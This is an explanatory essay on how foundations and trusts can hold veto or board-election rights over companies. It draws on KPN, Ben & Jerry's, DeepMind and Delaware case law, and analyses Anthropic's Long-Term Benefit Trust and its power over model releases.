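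The new shares roughly doubled the total number of votes, so América Móvil's portion fell from just under 30% to just under 15%. Even with 98% of the ordinary shares, it would have had only 49% of the votes. The foundation would usually have a majority at a meeting, because some ordinary shareholders never vote. If the holders of 80% of the ordinary shares voted, the foundation would cast about 56% of the votes.

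The foundation objected that América Móvil had announced its bid without consulting KPN first. It said it was protecting the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, unions and Dutch society (Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN, 2013). This is a very broad mandate, and KPN's shareholders might have preferred to decide for themselves whether to accept the €2.40 offer.

At the end of September, *Mexican telecoms invader comes up against Dutch fortress* (Blenkinsop, 2013) reported that the foundation had forced América Móvil to negotiate and that the company was now discussing price. Connectivity Business reported that América Móvil abandoned the bid in October and blamed the foundation for making the takeover "impossible". A bidder that has failed to agree a price has some reason to blame someone else, but without the foundation América Móvil would not have needed KPN's agreement to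 go ahead.

In November the foundation asked KPN to call a shareholders' meeting to cancel the foundation's preference shares. Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* (2013) reported that the foundation said it could act again if necessary. The foundation had held nearly half of KPN's votes for only a few months, and investors can accept a temporary power like this more easily than a permanent one.

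For an AI developer, an option like this could deter a hostile buyer, but it would do nothing to stop a reckless model release.

### The 1% share in steward-owned firms

Steward-owned companies use a simple veto. In a common version, the stewards who run the business hold 99% of the votes, and a foundation holds the other 1% along with a veto over any change that would undo the arrangement. The stewards cannot sell the company for their own profit or change the articles to let themselves take profits out, but they otherwise run the business as they like.

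The veto works because the articles separately require the foundation's consent, and under German law the other members generally can't take away a special right of this kind without its holder's agreement. The foundation's 1% stake is far too small to be a blocking minority, even in a German GmbH.

Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to pay for tree planting, adopted the structure in 2018. Its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company or take profits from it, and the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership, received the veto. The foundation only has to recognise and refuse attempts to sell the company or extract its profits, so it does not need to understand search engines.

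The public record shows hardly any refusals under these vetoes. The vetoes may deter people from trying, or owners who volunteer for such a structure may rarely want to leave it. Few of the companies have faced an offer as large as an AI developer would attract. The narrow list is still a good model for the sale and purpose terms of the clause above. It doesn't help with releases, because decisions about them need the judgement that the 1% share is designed to avoid.

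### Ben & Jerry's: a board inside somebody else's company

The vetoes described so far all applied in companies with more than one owner, and they restrained shareholders outside the body that held the veto. Restraining shareholders is much harder in a wholly owned subsidiary. A body inside the subsidiary that objects to the parent's plans has to restrain the only owner, which also supplies the money and appoints the managers.

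Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, tried to solve this by contract when Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement set up an independent board at the subsidiary, most of whose members Unilever did not choose. It had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

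The arrangement lasted two decades without a public legal fight, until the two areas of responsibility came into conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board saw this as a matter of social mission, but it was also a decision about where to sell a product, which seems like an operational matter. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could continue selling in the territories.

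The board sued Unilever the following month. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the arrangement, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. By then Unilever had completed the sale. The two sides settled in December, and Zinger kept the business.

In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped the company from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, without the consultation the merger agreement required. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

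In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already declared that Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, no longer met the criteria to serve. Before the end of the year, Magnum changed the board's membership by introducing new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' service, that made Mittal and two of her colleagues ineligible.

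Because term limits are a respectable governance rule, Magnum could use one to change who sat on the board without abolishing it or disputing its powers. A contract that protects a body's powers therefore also has to protect its membership. The Reuters trustees are better protected because Thomson Reuters' own board has only two seats on their nomination committee, which also includes press associations and people appointed after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights.

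### DeepMind: asking after the sale

The AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, never obtained a veto. Google promised its founders an ethics board as part of the acquisition, but never published the board's membership, and the board had no visible effect on the company. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. In April 2021, DeepMind's leaders had told staff that the talks were over and that Google had turned them down.

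The founders had more bargaining power before the sale, when they had something Google wanted and could have gone elsewhere. Afterwards, they were asking Google to give up control of a laboratory it had bought and was still funding. In 2019, DeepMind's parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. The founders could credibly threaten to resign, because the field depends on a few researchers, but they could not take the company or its computers with them. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

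Ben & Jerry's negotiated its board before the sale closed and had it written into the merger agreement. That gave it enough of a legal right to litigate, and two lawsuits followed. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had no right they could take to court.

### What made a veto hold

Timing explains part of the difference between these cases. Founders can easily grant a veto while they still own the company, and investors who arrive later buy their shares on those terms. The Founders Share dates from when Reuters went public. A holder who already has one veto can also give consent in exchange for another, as the Reuters trustees seem to have done in 2018.

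How a consent right is enforced probably matters more than how much it covers. Ben & Jerry's board had a wide mandate, but to enforce it the board had to persuade a judge, after the event, that money could not repair the damage. KPN's foundation, and the Reuters trustees when they faced Murdoch, had crude powers that took effect without a court. The Economist's trustees benefit from the buyer's caution, because a buyer about to pay for a quarter of a company will not hand over the money until its lawyers have seen the necessary consents.

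A model release has no such counterparty. Customers won't ask to see the Trust's consent before they use a new model, and the company can release one in an afternoon. A release veto therefore needs a remedy that works without outside help, which is why the model clause gives the Trust control of the board after a breach. The company could also add a practical check, such as barring its cloud provider from serving a model above Level 2 without a certificate from the Trust. The provider would have to agree, and one that is also a large investor in the company might be reluctant.

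However well a veto is drafted, its holder still has to decide whether to use it. The Reuters trustees had a good veto in 2007 and decided, for reasons that were at least defensible, to allow the acquisition. Refusing is easier when the company will survive the refusal, so a veto is likely to be weakest when the developer most needs money.

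## Contractual vetoes and the limits set by Delaware law

A company can also grant a consent right by contract, without creating a special share. Investors often sign such agreements, and a charity or trust could ask for one too.

*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes an agreement of this kind. Goosehead, an American insurance business, went public in 2018. Its founders and a few other early owners obtained the right to approve mergers, purchases or sales of assets worth more than 15% of the company's total, share issues above $50 million, charter amendments, new lines of business, and decisions about senior executives. They would keep these rights as long as they owned at least 10% of the common stock. They initially held more than half the votes, and after they sold enough shares to lose that majority, the agreement still gave them detailed control. In 2022 the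 company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its shares fell more than 21% in a day.

### How a contract differs from the charter

Anyone can obtain a company's charter, because the company files it with the state, but a private company can keep its agreements with investors confidential. Listed companies generally have to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, so the difference matters most before a company lists. This secrecy weakens a mission-bound body, because employees and journalists cannot point out that a company has broken an agreement they have not seen.

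A contract is in one way harder to change than a charter, because every party must agree to an amendment unless the contract provides otherwise. Stockholders can always amend a charter by following the statutory procedure, though the holder of a veto share can get nearly the same protection through its class vote. But if the trust itself agrees to weaken its veto, it can usually change a contract privately with the board, while a charter change needs a stockholder vote and a public filing. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so a company that buys the developer's models and computers does not have to honour the trust's veto unless it agrees to.

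Charter and contractual vetoes differ most in what happens after a breach. An act that breaks the charter can be void, with no legal effect from the start. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can ask a court for money or for an order to stop. Money is little use to a purpose trust, which loses none when the company releases a dangerous model, so the trust would need to get an order before the release. A careful drafter would therefore have the company agree in advance that a breach causes irreparable harm, the point on which Ben & Jerry's board lost in 2022. Delaware judges often give weight to such a clause, though they don't have to grant the order.

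### Microsoft and OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft, its largest outside investor, did not control OpenAI, but OpenAI needed its agreement. Microsoft held a right to a capped share of the profits rather than ordinary stock, and it had licence and cloud agreements tied to the old structure, none of which OpenAI could replace on its own. Records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reportedly show that Microsoft also had a right to approve "major decisions", including changes to the company's structure.

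Delay would have been expensive for OpenAI, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut billions of dollars from a planned investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and a final agreement in October. Microsoft announced its support for the new structure. It received a stake of roughly 27%, which it valued at about $135 billion, and rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

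The announcements describe Microsoft's stake and commercial rights but mention no continuing veto over mergers, share issues or model releases. Microsoft may have one in an agreement that neither company has published. Without one, its 27% stake would not have been enough to block a merger under Delaware's default thresholds. Its licence protects it in a different way, by letting it keep using the models even when it disagrees with OpenAI's decisions.

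The change of legal form also affected what Microsoft could ask for. OpenAI's for-profit arm had been a limited liability company, and Delaware law let its members divide power almost as they liked. The new company, OpenAI Group PBC, is a corporation, so any veto over its board must comply with section 141(a).

### The *Moelis* case

Section 141(a) gives the board authority to manage the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A contract is neither, which raises the question of how far a company can limit its board's authority by contract.

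In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to enforce agreements that remove, "in a very substantial way", the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management. This test cannot apply to every contract, because a loan agreement also restricts a board. Later decisions applied it to agreements about how the company governs itself, but not to commercial contracts.

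By 2024 many listed companies had agreements that were hard to reconcile with that test. Hiatt (2025), in *Potential Fiduciary Implications Presented by Shareholder Agreements Post-DGCL Section 122(18)*, calls them "new wave" agreements. Traditionally, stockholders agreed with one another on how to vote. In new wave agreements, the company itself makes promises to a favoured stockholder, who can often keep control after selling shares or being diluted.

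Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, signed an agreement of this kind when the bank went public in 2014. The board needed his prior approval for eighteen categories of decision. Some were large, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or any issue of preferred stock. Others were part of running the business, including the annual budget, dividends, the appointment of senior officers, important contracts and lawsuits, and any borrowing above $20 million. The bank also needed his approval to change its name. The agreement required the board to recommend his candidates for director and to fill their seats with his choices if they left.

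A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster held that the eighteen approval rights violated section 141(a) and were void. He judged them together and concluded that with all of them in force "the Board is not really a board". He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful. He also said the bank could probably have achieved most of what it wanted by putting the rights in its charter or attaching them to a special class of stock.

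Lawyers whose clients had already signed similar contracts reacted quickly and critically, because the decision threatened what had become a market practice (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The legislature responded with section 122(18), which the governor signed on 17 July 2024. *Soap Opera Summer* (2024) reports supporters' argument that it would save hundreds of existing agreements, and describes the rhetoric around the bill as arguably overheated.

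Section 122(18) lets a corporation make governance agreements with its current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* lists three kinds of promise the section covers: that the company will not do something, that it will get someone's approval before acting, and that it or another person will act in a certain way. The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers contracts signed earlier, but Zeberkiewicz (2024), in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, notes that it does not affect lawsuits already pending. The *Moelis* appeal therefore continued under the old law.

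On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery decision on the narrow ground that the pension fund had sued too late. Under the doctrine of laches, a court can reject a claim when the claimant has waited unreasonably long. The claims arose in 2014, and the court applied a three-year limit by analogy with the ordinary statute of limitations (HSF Kramer, 2026). The fund had waited nearly ten years.

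Laches cannot bar a challenge to a void act, so the court first had to decide whether the approval rights were void or merely voidable. A voidable act takes effect unless someone successfully challenges it, and the company can defend it or have it ratified. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) sets out the test that the court adopted, under which an act is void only if the challenger shows that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. Moelis & Company could have put each approval right in its charter, so the rights were at most voidable, and the delay defeated the claim.

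The court's judgment restored Ken Moelis's vetoes, but the court expressly declined to decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a). Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also avoided ruling on the substance of the section 122 amendment.

When Laster approved a settlement at Goosehead in June 2026, he read the Supreme Court's reasoning more broadly. He took it to mean that a charter can include a long list of very detailed approval rights, that a judge need not consider their combined effect, and that no core area of board power is off limits. These inferences are plausible, since the Supreme Court said that each of the Moelis rights could have gone into a charter. But the decision he was interpreting had reversed his own, and both sides at Goosehead wanted the settlement approved. The Supreme Court could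 still take a narrower view in a case where someone argues for it.

### What a contract can do now

A mission-bound body that owns stock in a developer can now obtain a broad contractual veto, including one over model releases. The main limit is that the contract cannot conflict with the charter or contain anything Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

| Provision | By contract with a stockholder | In the charter |
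|---|---|---|
| A trust must approve mergers, share issues or model releases | Yes, if the charter does not conflict with it | Yes |
| The trust owns no stock and does not plan to buy any | Section 122(18) does not apply, although an ordinary commercial contract can restrict the company | Yes |
| The trust alone elects some of the directors | Not by itself; the company can nominate the trust's candidates, but stockholders elect them | Yes, through a class of stock |
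| Some directors have more votes than others | No | Yes |
| Directors escape all liability for disloyalty | No | No |
| Nobody can ever change the arrangement | No, because the parties can amend it together | No, because the statute always allows amendment |

A mission-bound body must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner of stock, to use section 122(18). A trust could qualify by buying one ordinary share. The contract can require approval from someone who did not sign it, so a foundation that owns stock could sign a contract that requires the company to get an independent laboratory's approval for each release.

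Courts may apply section 122(18) to contracts that are not called stockholder agreements. In *Masimo v. Kiani*, decided by the Court of Chancery in April 2026, Joe Kiani claimed severance and a special payment of 2.7 million stock units under his employment agreement with Masimo, the medical device company he founded and ran until he lost his board seat. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026) reports that the court treated the agreement as a stockholder agreement under section 122(18). A mission-bound body that funds research or supplies computing power to a developer in which it owns shares therefore has reason to check whether the section covers its contract.

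A governance contract that falls outside section 122(18) is easier to challenge, but may become harder to challenge over time. If the company could have put the same right in its charter, the right is probably voidable rather than void, and a stockholder who waits more than about three years may be too late to challenge it. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in May 2026 to an agreement at the insurance broker BRP, after the plaintiff conceded that, under this reasoning, her claim was too late.

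Directors who use Section 122(18) still owe fiduciary duties, which they can breach by signing an unfair agreement or by following it in particular circumstances. The section requires the company to receive something in return, but lets the board set the minimum. But the board cannot treat control as worthless. Delaware judges setting lawyers' fees in cases about control have valued it at roughly 1% to 5% of a company's market value. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that would be $10 billion to $50 billion. A board that gave a trust this much power would want a record of what the company got for it, such as credibility with governments or with the researchers it hopes to hire.

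Goosehead's settlement shows one way to reduce the risk of a fiduciary challenge. The founders kept most of their approval rights, but the settlement added a "fiduciary out", which lets the board act without their approval if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it. The board must normally notify the founders and hear their objections first.

A fiduciary out would weaken a release veto considerably. Suppose a trust refuses to approve a model and the board believes that a competitor will release something similar the next week. The board could decide that its duties require it to release the model anyway. The trust would still have advance notice, a chance to object, and perhaps a few days to seek a court order. A veto with no exception would give the trust a stronger right, but it would also give stockholders a stronger reason to sue. Putting the veto in the charter, as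 section 141(a) allows, would be safer.

### When a veto holder owes duties to others

A holder that uses a veto aggressively enough to control the company owes duties to the other stockholders. This happened at Basho Technologies, a database start-up.

Laster (2018), in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, found that the investment firm Georgetown had gained control of Basho through its power over the company's fundraising. In June 2012 Georgetown bought most of Basho's new Series F preferred stock. As the majority holder, Georgetown could block Basho from issuing any stock that ranked equal to or above the Series F. Start-ups usually raise money by selling new preferred stock of that rank, so Basho could not easily find other investors without Georgetown's approval.

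Chester Davenport, who ran Georgetown, wrote to colleagues that the financing had made Georgetown "the sole life line of the Company for money". He wanted to take full control in return for another $5 million and then sell Basho quickly.

Basho's chief executive kept looking for other funding, and in September 2012 the venture capital firm Updata offered to invest $10 million at a valuation of $71 million. Georgetown would have lost some of its blocking rights under the deal. Davenport announced that Georgetown would not consent, and the board turned to a loan from Georgetown instead. A Japanese customer, Tokyo Electron Devices, then offered $3.75 million at a valuation of $81.5 million, though it mainly wanted commercial concessions. Davenport told his team that the chief executive was trying to take away Georgetown's blocking rights but that they had "outflanked him months ago".

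By January 2013 Basho was close to running out of money, and Georgetown forced through a new financing, the Series G, on terms that favoured itself. It also gained a majority of the votes. Several directors, managers and important employees left. Other investors saw how Georgetown had behaved and stayed away. Basho went into receivership in 2016, and its shares were worthless.

Because Georgetown controlled Basho in the Series G financing, it had to prove that the terms were entirely fair, and it failed. The court ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay about $17.5 million in damages for the financing and about $2.8 million for their later conduct. A Georgetown employee on Basho's board was also liable for the $2.8 million. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2019.

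Georgetown's refusal of Updata's money would probably not have been enough on its own. But Georgetown repeatedly used refusals to close off Basho's alternatives, then sold the company its own expensive financing. A trust that refuses to approve a model release and asks for nothing is in a much better position. A foundation that blocks a developer's outside funding and then offers its own money on terms generous to itself would be taking the same risk as Georgetown.

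### The 2025 definition of a controlling stockholder

In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 to define a controlling stockholder by statute. Until then judges had decided case by case whether a minority holder had control, as they did in *Basho*. The new definition covers a person who:

- holds most of the votes in the general election of directors, or most of the votes for directors who together control the board;
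- has a right, by contract or otherwise, to cause the election of its chosen nominees to a majority of the board; or
- holds at least a third of those votes and also has managerial authority, which together give it as much power as a majority holder would have.

The definition does not depend on economic ownership. A trust whose single share elects four of seven directors is therefore a controlling stockholder, even if the share never pays anything. A foundation that can elect only three of the seven is not one unless it has enough votes or other rights to meet the test another way.

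A body with only a veto falls outside the definition of a controlling stockholder if it holds less than a third of the votes, however many consent rights it has. This appears to narrow *Basho*. A future investor with 20% of the votes could behave much as Georgetown did and argue that it was never a controlling stockholder. The other stockholders could still sue the directors who approved the financing, and perhaps claim that the investor helped those directors breach their duties.

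Being a controlling stockholder matters mainly when the holder makes a deal with the company or gets a benefit that other stockholders do not. A trust with no financial interest will rarely do either, but it might ask the company to pay its trustees more, or to give money to a charity that one of them runs. The statute refers to a "financial or other benefit", so a stockholder might argue that progress towards the trust's mission counts, although that would turn almost every decision a trust influences into a conflict of interest.

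The amended statute offers safe harbours, procedures that protect a transaction from challenge. Either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders can approve most transactions with a controlling stockholder. Taking a company private needs both. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that meeting the conditions protects directors, officers and controlling stockholders from damages and court orders. A director elected by the trust can sit on the committee, because under the statute election by an interested party does not by itself disqualify a director.

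Stockholders challenged the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the safe harbours and their application to past transactions. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court reasoned that the legislature had acted within its authority and had not taken away the Court of Chancery's power to hear equitable claims. Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* contrasts the new definition with the fact-intensive analysis it replaced.

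A controlling stockholder may also owe duties when it votes to change the status quo. In a January 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery held that a controller voting this way must not harm the company or its other stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. The court said a controller is generally free to vote against a change, so a trust that blocks a sale faces less legal risk than one that replaces the board to force a sale through. The 2025 amendments have since limited a controller's liability for damages when it was merely careless.

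### Stock exchange rules

A company that lists its shares also has to follow its exchange's rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both allow a company to list with unequal voting rights. Founders can hold shares with ten votes each, and a trust can hold a special share that elects most of the board, as long as the company sets up and discloses these arrangements before listing.

Once a company is listed, stock exchange rules bar it from disproportionately reducing the voting rights of its existing public stockholders. For example, it may not issue a new class of shares with extra votes, cap the votes of large holders or give more votes to people who have owned their shares for longer. The SEC tried to impose such a rule on the exchanges in 1988, but a federal court struck it down in 1990 because the SEC lacked the authority. The exchanges later adopted nearly identical rules themselves.

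A developer therefore could not normally list as an ordinary company and, a year later, give a trust the power to elect most of its board. The exchange might object even if stockholders approved the change. It is less clear that the exchange's rules would bar a contractual veto, because the public stockholders keep all their votes. But a new veto over mergers would make those votes less valuable, so a careful company would ask the exchange first. A mission-bound body that wants either right has good reason to insist on it before the shares start trading.

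Stock exchange rules normally require a majority of directors to be independent, and independent directors must choose or recommend board candidates and set executive pay. A company can opt out of these requirements if it is a "controlled company", meaning that one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. It still needs an independent audit committee and must tell investors that it is using the exemption.

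A body with only a veto does not make a company controlled, because a veto does not include the power to elect directors. The test for control is harder to apply when different share classes elect different directors, as at Anthropic. This is because the rule refers to voting power in general, and a trust might elect most of the board without voting on the remaining seats.

The exemption would let a controlling trust put its own appointees on the committee that selects future directors, whether or not they met the exchange's test of independence. Without the exemption, exchange rules can block a right that Delaware law might allow. Ken Moelis's agreement also entitled him to have his directors placed on board committees, but he waived that right to accommodate the exchange's rules for companies that are not controlled.

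## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, although it owns just one share, which will never pay a dividend. The trust kept this right when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. But the listing also gave the founders a majority of the general stockholder vote, so the trust now shares control with them.

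### The trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the body as a purpose trust under Delaware law whose purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' interests against that purpose.

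*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Anthropic's final prospectus, reports that the trust has five posts, one of which was vacant when the company filed the prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit.

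The first five trustees, named in 2023, included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both had left by the spring of 2024. The other three ran charities, including Neil "Buddy" Shah, who now chairs the trust. Later appointees came more from law and foreign policy. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, followed in January 2026.

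Anthropic has no vote on who becomes a trustee, although it says the trustees consult it. This protects the trust from the management it is supposed to watch. It also makes a complacent group of trustees hard for outsiders to correct, since only the trustees routinely decide on reappointments.

### From one seat to four

Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The number of board seats the trust could fill was to rise in stages from one of five to three of five, as time passed and Anthropic raised money. By February 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four of them.

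The trust has been slow to use its right to elect directors. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a LessWrong post critical of an earlier charter, complained that the trust had not replaced Luke Muehlhauser after he left the board. The trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, which gave the trust's choices a majority for the first time.

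The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board seat by seat. loops, who writes on LessWrong under that name, presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. With his seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, so the trust went at least five months of 2026 without the majority it was entitled to. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

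### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders through their own shares | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
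| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors; generally no other vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

Each founder who is still a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote.

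The founders also have votes through their Class A holdings, which Financial Express lists and which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to documents filed with the registration statement and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

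Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest commercial partners out of the general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the extra shares the underwriters could buy. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public sale. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each. The new votes dilute those of the other Class A shares, because Class F has a fixed percentage of the vote.

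### The seven seats

The general vote elects three directors and the trust elects four. The table shows who held each seat in early October 2026 and how the listing changed the way that seat is filled.

| Director in October 2026 | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common stockholders | General vote |
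| Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps resigned | The trust | The trust |

The trust kept its four board seats, but outside investors who hold preferred stock lost the right to elect a director by themselves. Stockholders now fill that seat by a general vote, which the founders can win even if every other stockholder opposes them. Protos reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that buyers of Class A shares cannot change the outcome of an election "regardless of how they vote".

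Zinner reports that one of the trust's seats also needs an additional approval, reportedly from a nominating committee. If so, the trust could freely choose three of the seven directors but would need someone else's agreement to choose the fourth.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the registration statement, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic is using that status's exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. If this is the committee whose approval the trust needs, the trust's control of the board has allowed her to help decide who fills one of the trust's own seats.

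### Could the trust's directors outvote the founders?

Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. If the trust has filled all four seats and its directors agree with the trustees, those directors can stop the release by four votes to three. They could also dismiss the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% would not help, because neither decision goes to a stockholder vote.

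The trust's directors have to stay united, however. If one of the four sides with the founders, the founders win by the same margin. The trust can remove that director, and the threat of removal is probably its strongest means of persuasion. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so a conscientious director might reject the trustees' view of the risk and accept being removed.

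Removal also works less well for the seat that needs the committee's approval. If the trust removed the director in that seat and the committee refused every replacement, the board would be split three to three. A proposal ordinarily fails on a tied vote, but if the new charter keeps the old tie-break, the chief executive's side would win unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but the tied motion would fail anyway.

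It would take at least four united directors to replace the members of a committee that obstructed the trust. The trust might therefore need its fourth director in place before it could change the committee that approves the fourth director.

An empty seat weakens the trust in a second way. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or charter amendment before it goes to the stockholders. With four directors in place, the trust's side can block either one in the board vote, and the founders can block it in the stockholder vote. Each therefore has something close to a veto over a sale of the company or a change in its stated purpose. With one seat empty and the tie-break in force, the founders' side could get such a proposal through the board and then, unless the charter sets a higher threshold, approve it with the Class F share. The trust can best protect itself against this by keeping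 its seats full.

### What the trust can do itself

The trustees have four direct powers. They can elect directors, remove them, receive advance notice of some important actions, and give advice. The power over directors also makes the trust a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 definition.

The trust's other powers depend on its right to notice, because trustees who learn of a decision afterwards can't influence it. loops found that the charter in force before the listing required the company to warn the trust before, for example, transferring a sufficiently capable model or before most of the company's shares changed hands. Making a model available to customers over the internet may not count as transferring it, so for ordinary releases the trustees may have to rely on what directors and managers tell them.

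The trust cannot veto a release, order one to stop or dismiss the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit, it has power over him through the board. If the existing directors refused to act, the trustees would have to agree among themselves, remove directors, find willing replacements, obtain any necessary approval and wait for the new board to meet. With candidates ready, this might take only a few days, but even that may be too slow to stop a release.

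The power to choose directors is therefore better suited to slow decisions, such as whether to keep the chief executive or how much to spend on safety research. It can also have an effect without anyone using it, if managers know that most of the board owes its seats to the trust and plan accordingly.

Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk, whose two members in October, Liddell and Narasimhan, were both elected by the trust. The board could give this committee a standing power to halt releases, as OpenAI has done with its own safety committee. Using that power would be much faster than replacing directors.

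The trustees also have no control over Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the board held back a profitable model, Anthropic might miss those targets and have more trouble paying for the next model. Zinner adds that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, so it could afford a delay more easily now than in most years since it was founded.

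### Who can override the trust

The charter protects the trust's share quite well. According to loops, before the listing the Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders overrule the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

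This matters because the trust agreement governs the holder of the Class T share. A right that requires the trust's consent is only as safe as the trust. Even if the share itself stayed the same, anyone who can rewrite the trust agreement without the trustees' approval might be able to replace them or tell them how to vote.

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other stockholders.

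The figure usually reported, 85% of the voting power, comes from an earlier charter, which also had a second route at 75%. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the 85% threshold applied from one year after the trust's seats had fully phased in, and dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. A language model did the page's fact checks, so they need some caution.

The 85% threshold was high enough that stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could have saved the trust by voting against a change. The danger was that a private company has few large stockholders, so management could have approached them one by one. In June 2026, Fortune described the power as belonging to a supermajority of Anthropic's investors and called it a kill switch.

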